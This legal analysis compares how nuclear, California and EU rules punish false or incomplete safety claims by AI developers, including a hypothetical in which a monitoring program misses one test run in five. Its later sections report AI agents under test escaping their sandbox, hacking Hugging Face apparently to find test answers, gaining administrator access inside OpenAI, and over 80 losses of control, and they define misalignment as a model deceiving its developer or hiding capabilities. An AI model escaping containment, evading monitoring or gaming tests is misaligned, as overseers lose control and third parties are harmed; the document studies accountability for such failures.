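If the Commission suspects that the developer's list of testers is false, it can ask more questions before it opens a case. After opening one, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the developer at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting documents. The developer can see the documents that the Commission relies on, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file, except the authorities' internal papers, but may not share it with the developer.

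The developer's defence must be "correct, complete and not misleading". This is the closest the EU rules come to a general accuracy duty for model providers, but it applies only to companies already facing a fine. The implementing regulation does not set a separate penalty for a false defence. The Commission could try to rely on the broad reading of Article 101, under which a fine does not depend on a request. It can also reopen a case that it closed because of false information.

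The developer can challenge any fine in the EU's courts, which have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the false answer to impose a fine. Each new request or other step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### What the rules leave out

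The most important limit is that the Commission must first ask for the information. An answer is "incomplete" only if it leaves out something the Commission asked for. If the Commission asks about tests run before release, and the alarming test took place a week after release, the developer can leave it out without giving an incomplete answer. Another duty may require the developer to report the result, but Article 91 doesn't. The nuclear rule goes further, because a reactor company must volunteer any information it has recognised as having significant implications for safety.

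The nuclear rule also covers records a company must keep, even if no inspector asks for them. The AI Act requires model providers to keep technical documentation, which the Commission can request. A provider with false documentation supplies false information only when it sends that documentation to the Commission. Until then, the Commission would have to argue that false documentation doesn't satisfy the record-keeping duty.

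Developers also have no express duty to correct an answer. Suppose a developer answers carefully in September, then discovers in November that a fifth organisation had tested the model through a subsidiary. The September answer was not negligent, and Article 91 does not require the developer to update it. A request could reduce this problem by asking for updates until a certain date.

Articles 91, 99(5) and 101 do not cover public statements. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits companies from misleading consumers about their products, and a separate directive covers misleading advertising to businesses. The Market Abuse Regulation prohibits false or misleading signals about securities traded on EU markets, which could cover a listed AI company's claims about its models.

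A developer that published a false safety report on its website might therefore not be fined under these three articles. But if the Commission then asked whether the report was accurate and the developer said yes, the developer would have supplied false information in reply to a request. The Commission can bring almost any public claim about a model's safety under Article 101 by asking the developer about it, if it needs the answer to assess the developer's compliance with the Act.

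### Which powers are in force?

By December 2026 the Commission could fine companies for false answers, but many of the duties that national authorities would ask about had not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 99, including national fines for false answers | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 101, Commission fines for model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Office's new powers over some AI systems | 2 August 2026 |
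| Main duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The detailed procedure for Commission cases took effect on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* says full enforcement doesn't start until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. Before then, a company could object to a request for information about an older model's compliance by arguing that the Commission doesn't need it yet, but that argument would be a weak excuse for lying in response.

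The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 101. In Article 99 they added the concession for small mid-caps, new duties whose breach can lead to a fine, and more detail on the penalties that states may choose. Their largest effect on Article 99(5) came indirectly, from postponing the Act's main duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months from August 2026. A national authority has little reason to question a recruitment company about duties that do not yet apply, but it can still ask about practices that the Act already prohibits, such as some forms of emotion recognition at work.

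Article 99 also depends on each member state to set up its own penalty system, and states have moved at different speeds. Denmark had a national law in force by August 2025. The following month, Italy passed an AI law that named its authorities but left the details of penalties to later decrees. The European Parliament and Council cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Article 99(5) is unlikely to deter anyone in a country without a working authority.

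The Commission has publicly confirmed that it has sent requests for information. In August it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv reported. In October it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It later asked both companies how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission had not announced any fine for a false answer by early December.

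*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Commission may request only information that it needs for its work under the Act, so a company could challenge a request by arguing that the incident falls outside the Act. But a company that chose to answer, and answered falsely, would probably struggle to defend itself by arguing that the incident was legal, because Article 101 treats a false answer as a separate breach.

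### How the EU has punished misleading information about mergers

The Commission has no record of fines under the AI Act, but it has used a similar rule in merger control for years. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and wait for its approval. Under the EU Merger Regulation, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect or misleading information, either in the notification or in reply to a request. It can fine a company for an incomplete reply only if it requested the information by formal decision.

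The best-known case began in 2014, when Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp. The Commission asked whether Facebook could combine the two companies' data about the same person. Facebook replied that it could not reliably match WhatsApp users to their Facebook accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission found that automatic matching was already possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff knew it. In May 2017 it concluded that Facebook had been at least negligent and fined it €110 million.

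The fine was about 0.4% of Facebook's 2016 turnover, and it would probably have been higher if Facebook had not admitted the breach and cooperated. The Commission fined Facebook even though the false answer had not changed its decision on the merger, because its reasoning had already allowed for the possibility that Facebook could match the accounts. The NRC similarly penalised the North Anna utility although the site was safe.

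General Electric made a simpler false statement in January 2017, when it was buying LM Wind Power, a maker of wind turbine blades. It told the Commission that it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. The Commission learned from another company's information that General Electric was already offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. General Electric withdrew its notification and submitted a corrected one 11 days later, and the Commission approved the deal. In April 2019 the Commission still fined General Electric €52 million for negligence. The NRC would often have imposed no fine after such a quick correction.

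The third case concerned an omission. In 2015 the Commission allowed the German company Merck to buy Sigma-Aldrich, an American maker of laboratory chemicals, on condition that part of Sigma-Aldrich's business was sold to a competitor. Sigma-Aldrich did not disclose iCap, a research project on a new kind of packaging closely connected with the business being sold. The Commission found three breaches, one in a formal submission about the sale and two in replies to its questions. It concluded that Sigma-Aldrich had acted intentionally or at least negligently, and fined it €7.5 million in May 2021.

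These cases suggest that the Commission will punish carelessness as well as lies, without having to show that a false answer did any harm. The Facebook case is particularly relevant to AI because Facebook said it lacked a technical ability, and the Commission used what Facebook's own engineers knew to show that this was wrong. A developer might similarly tell the Commission that its model can't carry out a cyberattack. If the developer's staff have seen the model do it, the Commission could show negligence without having to settle any difficult scientific questions.

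AI enforcement may turn out differently from merger enforcement. A merging company needs the Commission's approval to complete its deal, and the Commission can revoke an approval that was based on false information. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before its release, so a developer has less reason to volunteer information and no approval to lose. As a partial substitute, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, in urgent cases where it sees signs of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

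Merging companies also have competitors, customers and suppliers who know the industry and often want to tell the Commission about it. General Electric was trying to sell its new turbine, so other companies knew about it. Fewer outsiders can contradict a developer about tests it ran on an unreleased model. Many of the Commission's questions about AI have less definite answers, too. Whether General Electric was offering a 12-megawatt turbine was a question of fact, but experts can disagree about whether a developer's security is good enough. The AI rules should work best when the Commission asks for facts, such as the number of incidents, and worst when it asks for an assessment of risk.

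Even in merger control, the Commission has rarely fined companies for misleading information. It reviews several hundred mergers a year, and its fine against Facebook was the first of this kind under the regulation that took effect in 2004. The earlier regulation capped such fines at €50,000 per breach.

The cases were also slow. The Commission fined Facebook and General Electric more than two years after their false statements, and Sigma-Aldrich about six years after its own. AI developers replace their leading models much faster. A fine in 2029 for a false answer given in 2026 might deter the company from lying again, but would be too late to help anyone who had relied on the answer.

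## How would the same misstatement fare under each law?

A false claim can breach one of these laws but not the others, mainly because the laws protect different audiences. The table compares the nuclear rule with SB 53 and the EU's two sets of fines.

| | 10 CFR 50.9 | SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 101 (models) | EU AI Act, Article 99(5) (AI systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | The NRC | Anyone | The European Commission | National authorities, certifiers and, for some systems, the Commission's AI Office |
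| Trigger | Sending information, having to keep a record, or recognising a significant safety matter | Making a statement about catastrophic risk or the safety framework | Answering a request | Answering a request |
| Completeness | Required in all material respects | An omission counts only if it makes a statement misleading | Required within the scope of the request | Required within the scope of the request |
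| Mental state | None needed for false or incomplete information | Honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Intention or negligence | Not stated, but probably intention or negligence |
| Duty to correct | Yes, once the company recognises the information as significant | None | None | None |
| Records covered | Those that a rule, order or licence requires | None | Only those the company supplies | Only those the company supplies |
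| Liability of individuals | Yes, under 10 CFR 50.5 | None | None | None |
| Maximum fine | $372,240 per violation per day | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, normally whichever is higher |
| Power to stop the activity | Yes, by suspending or revoking the licence | None | In some cases, by keeping a model off the market | In some cases, by ordering a system off the market |

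### A false claim about monitoring

Suppose a frontier developer with annual revenue of $20 billion has its newest model write software in thousands of internal test runs. The company claims to monitor all of them, meaning that a program reads everything the model does and alerts staff to anything dangerous. In fact, a fault causes the program to miss one run in five. Engineers reported the fault to their manager a month ago, but nobody told the person who wrote the claim.

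In the nuclear equivalent, a utility claims to inspect all its safety valves on schedule but misses one in five because of a fault in its scheduling software that maintenance staff have already reported.

SB 53 covers the developer's claim only if it concerns catastrophic risk or the safety framework, which it almost certainly does. The law requires a large developer's framework to address the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight, and monitoring is an obvious protection against that. The developer could still argue that a small, weak model poses no catastrophic risk, and that a false claim about monitoring it therefore falls outside the ban.

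| Variant | Utility, under 10 CFR 50.9 | Developer, under SB 53 | Developer, under the EU articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim appears in a published safety report | No breach, unless the utility also gives the report to the NRC | Breach | No breach |
| The company makes the claim in reply to an official request | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| The company says nothing about the gap | Breach if it left the gap out of a report to the NRC, or had recognised the gap as significant | No breach of the ban, unless the silence makes another statement misleading | No breach, unless the request covered the gap |
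| The company finds the error later and does not correct it | Breach | No breach if the original claim was honest and reasonable | No breach if the original answer was honest and careful |

### The claim appears in a published safety report

Only SB 53 clearly covers this case, and the outcome depends on its good-faith exception. The report's author honestly believed the claim. But the claim was probably not reasonable, because the company's engineers had reported the fault and a careful author would have asked them. If nobody had noticed the fault, and the author had checked the program's figures, the same false claim would probably have been lawful.

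The claim must also be materially false. A reader who expects monitoring to catch a misbehaving model would want to know that the monitoring misses a fifth of the runs. A gap of one run in 10,000 would usually be too small to matter, unless the missed runs were the most dangerous ones.

A utility that printed its valve claim in a public brochure would not breach 50.9, because it did not give the brochure to the NRC and no rule requires one. Missing the inspections might breach other rules. If a manager handed the brochure to an NRC inspector as evidence of good maintenance, 50.9 would apply.

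SB 53 covers more here than the nuclear and EU rules do. Customers deciding whether to use a model, and legislators deciding whether to regulate it, rely on what developers publish.

### The company makes the claim in reply to an official request

All the laws cover a false reply, but they require different proof. The NRC needs to show only that the valve claim was wrong and material. The fault report would affect the severity level. The NRC would probably find deliberate falsehood or careless disregard if the supervisor who received the report also signed the reply, but would probably treat the claim as an ordinary error if the person who signed knew nothing about the report.

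The European Commission would need to prove intention or negligence before fining the developer under Article 101. The engineers' report would be its best evidence, much as the knowledge of Facebook's engineers was in the WhatsApp case. The Commission would not need to prove that the error was material. "All" would be incorrect even if the program had missed only one run in 10,000, so a cautious developer would write "nearly all" and give the figure.

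The same false answer about the developer's chatbot would fall under Article 99(5), with its lower maximum.

SB 53 doesn't give any agency a specific power to ask a developer about its monitoring, so the question would have to come from the attorney general under general investigative powers. More often, the developer would probably make the claim in the summaries of internal risk that it sends the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. New York will require similar summaries from January 2027, and its legislature has told the office that receives them to consider passing them to the state's attorney general.

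### The company says nothing about the gap

For the utility, the answer depends on whether it sent the NRC a report. Suppose it has 100 valves and reports successful inspections of 80, without mentioning the other 20. Every sentence in the report is true, but it breaches 50.9 because it is incomplete. If the utility sends nothing and no other rule requires a report, the NRC must show that the utility recognised the problem's significance. A fault report marked "urgent, safety valves affected" would be good evidence of that, but one filed as a minor software bug would not.

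The developer can usually stay silent under SB 53's ban. Saying "We monitor our internal test runs" is riskier. The sentence doesn't include the word "all", but many readers would assume it means all or nearly all runs, so the attorney general could call it misleading.

The disclosure duties close part of this gap. If the developer's own risk assessment found that monitoring missed a fifth of the runs, a summary that left this out might not comply with SB 53. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk without specifying what the developer must assess. A developer that never assessed its monitoring would have nothing to summarise. It could still face a penalty if its framework promised to monitor every run, because breaking that promise is a separate violation.

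In Europe, the outcome depends on how the Commission words its request. If it asks a developer to describe its monitoring program, the developer can argue that a temporary fault was outside the question. If it asks what proportion of runs the program missed in the past six months, an answer without that figure is incomplete. The EU's completeness rule therefore works well only when officials know what to ask about.

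### The company finds the error later and does not correct it

In a slightly different case, the developer makes its claim in March, when the fault exists but nobody could reasonably have noticed it. Engineers discover the fault in June, and senior managers decide to say nothing.

A utility in the same position breached 50.9 in March, because a breach does not require knowledge or carelessness. Under the NRC's policy, the utility could avoid any enforcement action by promptly correcting the error in June. If it hid the error instead, the NRC could treat the original breach as more serious and issue a second citation.

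Under SB 53, the good-faith exception protects the March claim. The developer could remove the sentence from its website and leave it out of the next safety report without telling anyone it had been false.

The European Commission would also struggle to fine the developer for an answer that was careful in March. It could argue that failing to correct the answer was a continuing breach, since its procedural rules recognise "continuing or repeated conduct", for which the five-year limit on imposing a fine starts when the conduct ends. But Article 101 punishes a company for supplying false information, and the developer supplied it only once, so the Commission would do better to ask the question again.

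The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) offers a possible solution by requiring large developers to renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if the information in them materially changes. If the state required these statements to include a figure for monitoring coverage, a developer that discovered a material change would have to file a new statement, although the penalty for leaving false information uncorrected would be only $1,000 a day.

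### What the fines would mean for a $20 billion company

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $2.3 million an hour. The table shows the maximum fine for a single violation. The NRC's figure is for one day and is included only for scale, because the NRC does not regulate AI developers.

| Law | Maximum | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC rules | $372,240 | 0.002% | 10 minutes |
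| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, for a later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| EU, Article 99(5) | $200 million | 1% | Under 4 days |
| EU, Article 101 | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

The EU's fixed amounts of €7.5 million and €15 million don't matter for a company this large, because the percentages produce much higher figures.

Actual fines would probably be lower. A utility that made an honest error about its valves could pay nothing. If the Commission fined the developer about 0.4% of its turnover, as it did Facebook over WhatsApp, the fine would be $80 million, still 80 times California's maximum for one violation.

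### Counting violations by statement or by day

How violations are counted can matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Civil penalties*, each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If the NRC fined a utility the maximum for every day that a false valve claim remained in place, the total would pass California's $1 million on the third day, then reach $33.5 million after 90 days and about $136 million after a year. On day 538 it would pass the $200 million that the EU could fine our developer under Article 99(5).

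The NRC probably wouldn't go that far, since even at Davis-Besse it imposed fines for only one day of each accuracy violation. Its staff must also consult the commissioners before proposing a penalty for a single violation that exceeds three times the Level I amount. For a power reactor, that threshold is about $1.1 million.

Under SB 53, the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts repeated statements. Suppose the developer repeats its monitoring claim in a safety report, four summaries to the state and five interviews. The maximum is $10 million, or 0.05% of revenue, if each statement is a violation, and $1 million if the court treats all ten as one false claim. The attorney general would need 200 separate violations to match the EU's 1% maximum and 600 to match its 3% maximum.

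The attorney general could also try to count each day that the claim stayed on the developer's website as a separate violation, which would raise the maximum penalty to $90 million after 90 days. A court would probably reject this, because California has written daily penalties into other technology laws but not into SB 53. For example, the AI Transparency Act requires companies to help people identify AI-generated images, video and audio. *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4* sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation of that Act and treats each day as a separate violation. A company that hid the origin of AI-generated pictures for more than 200 days could therefore owe more than SB 53's $1 million maximum for one false statement about biological weapons.

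The EU articles require the Commission to consider how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine, but they do not multiply the fine by the day. Separate false answers can still lead to separate fines. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission fined Facebook €55 million for misleading information in its merger notification and another €55 million for a misleading reply.

Counting violations by day encourages companies to correct errors, because each day of delay can increase the penalty, while counting by statement encourages them only to stop repeating the error. A developer worried about SB 53 has a financial reason to drop the monitoring claim from its next interview, but little reason to tell readers that the claim in its last interview was wrong.

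### False internal records

The fault might also cause the monitoring program to log the missed runs as monitored. If a utility's software logged missed inspections as completed in a record required by the utility's licence, the record itself would breach 50.9. The developer's log would not breach SB 53's ban or the two EU articles until the company used it in a statement or an answer.

Under SB 53, a false log could even help the developer, because an author who checked it before publishing the claim could better argue that the claim was reasonable. This defence would be weak if engineers had already reported that the log was wrong, but strong if the fault was hard to find. The nuclear rule makes companies responsible for the quality of their required records, whereas SB 53 requires only that it was reasonable to rely on them.

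### Stopping the activity

The NRC can order an activity to stop, or suspend or revoke a licence, with immediate effect and without a prior hearing if public safety requires it or if the violation was wilful. A deliberate lie about the valves could therefore lead to an immediate order even if the valves turned out to be sound.

SB 53 gives California no power to stop the developer's test runs or keep its model off the market. The attorney general must win or settle a lawsuit even to collect a penalty. The NRC can impose a penalty itself after giving the company at least 20 days to respond, and the company must then request a hearing if it wants one.

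New York's filing rule looks a little like a licence, but the penalty for operating without a current disclosure statement is also $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs. A full year of the daily penalty would total $365,000, or about ten minutes of our developer's revenue.

The European Commission has more power than the states, because it can keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure. A false answer could be the breach that justifies such an order, but the Commission would still have to show that the monitoring gap created a risk of serious damage. Keeping the model off the market also wouldn't stop the developer from testing it internally, where the gap is. The Commission could argue that it can also order the developer to pause the unmonitored runs, because the rules give a market ban only as an example.

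### Are the differences justified?

The best reason for treating AI developers differently is that they do not need a licence. The NRC has particular decisions to make, and its staff can work out which facts those decisions require. California does not approve frontier models, so a general duty to tell the public every material fact about catastrophic risk would have no obvious limit. Developers would have to guess what a court might later consider important, and many would publish thousands of pages to be safe. The EU avoids this problem by letting officials choose what to ask developers.

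The terms used in AI safety are also less settled than those in nuclear safety. A valve inspection follows a written procedure, so an engineer can establish whether someone did it. Saying that an AI run was "monitored" might mean that a program saved a record of the run, that another AI model read the record, or that a person read it. Under strict liability, a developer that used the word in one reasonable sense could be punished because the regulator understood it in another.

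Developers may also change their monitoring programs every few days. If they had to report every change in coverage, regulators could miss important corrections among trivial ones. For a similar reason, the NRC decided in 1987 to limit its licensees' duty to volunteer information.

Strict rules might discourage voluntary disclosure too. SB 53 encourages developers to disclose more than the law requires. A developer that publishes its monitoring coverage may be volunteering that figure, and it might stop if every honest mistake risked a penalty. California also has a reason to set lower fines than the EU. The EU articles punish false answers to officials, while SB 53 also covers newspaper articles and political debate, where a $600 million penalty would raise much more serious free-speech problems.

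Critics can reply that the developer in the monitoring example only had to count its runs and read its engineers' fault reports, which involves no difficult science. A good-faith exception makes sense for a prediction that a model is unlikely to cause a disaster, but it is harder to justify for a count of what the company did.

Correction also matters more when the facts change quickly. A utility's accurate description of its valves in March will probably still be accurate in June, but an accurate description of an AI company's monitoring may not be. An uncorrected false statement does more damage in California than at the NRC, because California can't inspect the test runs or stop them, while the NRC can inspect the valves.

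Legislators also had other models. California's social media law, *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22678*, sets a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day for a company that "materially omits or misrepresents" required information in a report to the attorney general. The Ninth Circuit found part of this law probably unconstitutional. But a count of unmonitored test runs is much more factual than a definition of hate speech, so a similar rule for AI safety reports would have a better chance in court.

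The New York legislature's findings support the critics. The legislature found that some developers were not providing "consistent and sufficient" information, and it called for "standardized" and "objective" disclosures. Yet its Act lets each developer decide how to describe its own monitoring.

Treating honest mistakes leniently is reasonable for judgements about risk, at least while methods of testing models remain weak. The lack of a duty to correct them is much harder to defend. A state could require a large developer to correct a published factual claim about its safety measures within 15 days of recognising that it was materially false, the same period California allows for reporting most safety incidents. Such a rule would not require a licence, punish honest mistakes or make developers report every software change. In the example, the managers who learned of the fault in June would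 have to tell the public that the company had not monitored all its runs.

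## Have the AI provisions been used?

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, critics accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of breaking it. In November 2026 California sued the company, alleging that it had misled the public about how it tests its models. But the lawsuit's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. A court could therefore decide whether OpenAI's safety claims were misleading without interpreting SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

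### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by how much serious harm they could help cause. According to the model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the threshold on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

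A High rating requires extra safeguards against misuse by people and against misalignment, which here means that the model itself deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. If that is true, any claim that OpenAI had complied with the framework was false.

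OpenAI denied violating the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said that a High cybersecurity rating required the misalignment safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had clarified this in the safety report. OpenAI's indirect tests and its own experts suggested that the model lacked this ability, but the company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

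The critics rejected both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher pointed to page 29 of the safety report, where OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

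OpenAI's own description of GPT-5.3-Codex also gives the critics some support. The company wrote that the model could take on "long-running tasks" and make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". Neither phrase proves long-range autonomy as the framework uses the term, but a prosecutor would ask how the two differ.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. In February, the allegation had been denied, but there was no public finding.

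### Why ambiguous promises are hard to enforce

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the statement was about compliance with the framework, and the ban covers it. To prove the statement false, the attorney general would first have to establish what the framework required.

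| Reading of the framework | What the state would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Every High cybersecurity rating requires misalignment safeguards. | OpenAI released the model without them. |
| A High rating requires them only if the model also has long-range autonomy. | OpenAI released the model without them, and the model had long-range autonomy. |

On the second reading, the state would have to prove something that OpenAI itself cannot measure with confidence.

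Even if a court adopted the first reading, OpenAI could rely on the good-faith exception. It would argue that it honestly read its framework the second way and that this reading was reasonable. The explanation in the safety report would help OpenAI, because a company trying to hide a breach would be unlikely to draw attention to it. The state could reply that OpenAI thought of the narrower reading only when the model was ready for release. A court would probably decide the point based on internal messages from before the launch.

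The attorney general would have a better chance of proving that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework, because the good-faith exception does not apply to that violation. The court would still have to interpret the framework's wording. Judges in contract cases often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, and they might do the same here because OpenAI alone wrote the framework. But a framework is not a contract, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting frameworks.

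SB 53 also lets a large developer make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy before it released the model, which would have greatly weakened the Midas Project's complaint.

Gallagher describes a related problem at Anthropic, another leading developer. Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If this is right, a false claim to have followed the voluntary policy might not count as a false statement about compliance with the framework. The state would instead have to argue that the claim was misleading about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk.

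A dispute with Google in the same month was simpler. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model.

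That inference may be wrong, but Google's records would show which model it was, without anyone having to interpret a framework. If the spokesperson's answer was false, the remaining questions would be whether the error was material and whether Google had reasonable grounds for the statement.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anyone. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped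 Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The intrusion revived the February dispute. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had met its framework's requirements on misalignment.

KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. According to KQED, developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

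The second point is open to argument. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes evaluations designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to make the agents hack but did not ask them to escape, so the state could argue that the exclusion does not apply. It would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, not just that they exploited a flaw nobody was monitoring.

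The ban on false statements does not depend on whether a developer had to report anything. Suppose a developer announces in June that its most dangerous models cannot reach the internet during tests, and one of them reaches it in July without hurting anyone. The developer may not have to report the escape, but its June announcement could breach the ban if the announcement had no reasonable basis. A statement in August that the escape was unique could also breach the ban if the developer knew of others.

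A developer that says nothing runs less risk of violating a ban on false or misleading statements. KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were at the time the only leading developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment. The others may have had no escapes, or they may not have disclosed escapes that SB 53 did not require them to report.

### The states' first responses

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They warned that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, and demanded that it stop its advanced hacking tests until it showed that it could run them safely. None of the 15 states has enacted a ban like California's, so the officials had to rely on more general laws.

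They also told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and warned that a court could sanction the company if it did not. One category covers internal investigations and public statements about the intrusion, and another covers any earlier intrusion by an OpenAI model. Such records could show what the company knew when it made its public statements. SB 53's own retention rule largely does not preserve that evidence.

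California did not sign the letter and opened its own formal investigation. It served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

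### Which assurances California calls misleading

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts several of OpenAI's public assurances with the state's account of what happened.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. |
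| It monitored its models robustly. | It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out. | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and hundreds of agents took part in the attack. |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products. | It deliberately left out or removed protections while experimenting with its models and training them. |

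The right-hand column contains allegations, not findings. The state's opening paragraphs paraphrase the assurances without dating them, and the exact words will matter. Several days of unnoticed hacking would directly contradict a promise of "constant oversight". But if OpenAI wrote only that it uses monitoring, the state would have to persuade the court that readers understood this as a stronger promise.

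The last row may be the weakest. OpenAI could argue that everyone knows a company must remove a model's safety filters to test what the model can do without them. The state's better argument is that testing without filters requires stronger containment, and that OpenAI told the public it had this containment.

After the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This admission would make it hard for OpenAI to show that it had reasonable grounds for calling its monitoring robust. But it does not establish that the people who wrote the public assurances knew about the researchers' concerns.

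OpenAI might also argue that its methods were normal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many leading developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or written instructions to restrain them (reported in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Common practice could help OpenAI show that a statement was reasonable under SB 53, but it would help less if ordinary readers took "oversight" to mean that people were watching.

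The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the framework that SB 53 requires, that failure would violate SB 53 even if OpenAI had never made a public claim about them.

### Over 80 losses of control

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. In its response, as quoted in the press, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the number.

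The opening paragraphs of the state's complaint don't define a loss of control, so the 80 cases could include agents that visited a website they should not have, as well as serious break-ins. The complaint describes some serious examples, including one in which a swarm of agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

A company can publish a lower number than it gives a regulator without making a false statement. Suppose a developer describes ten incidents on its website and reports 80 to the state. If the website presents the ten as examples, the statement is incomplete but probably true, and SB 53's ban does not clearly cover it. The statement is false, and the ban clearly covers it, if the website presents the ten as every incident the company has found.

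The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR reported a further accusation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they should not have, which supports his point about the incidents. His argument is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because that claim depends on what OpenAI itself said.

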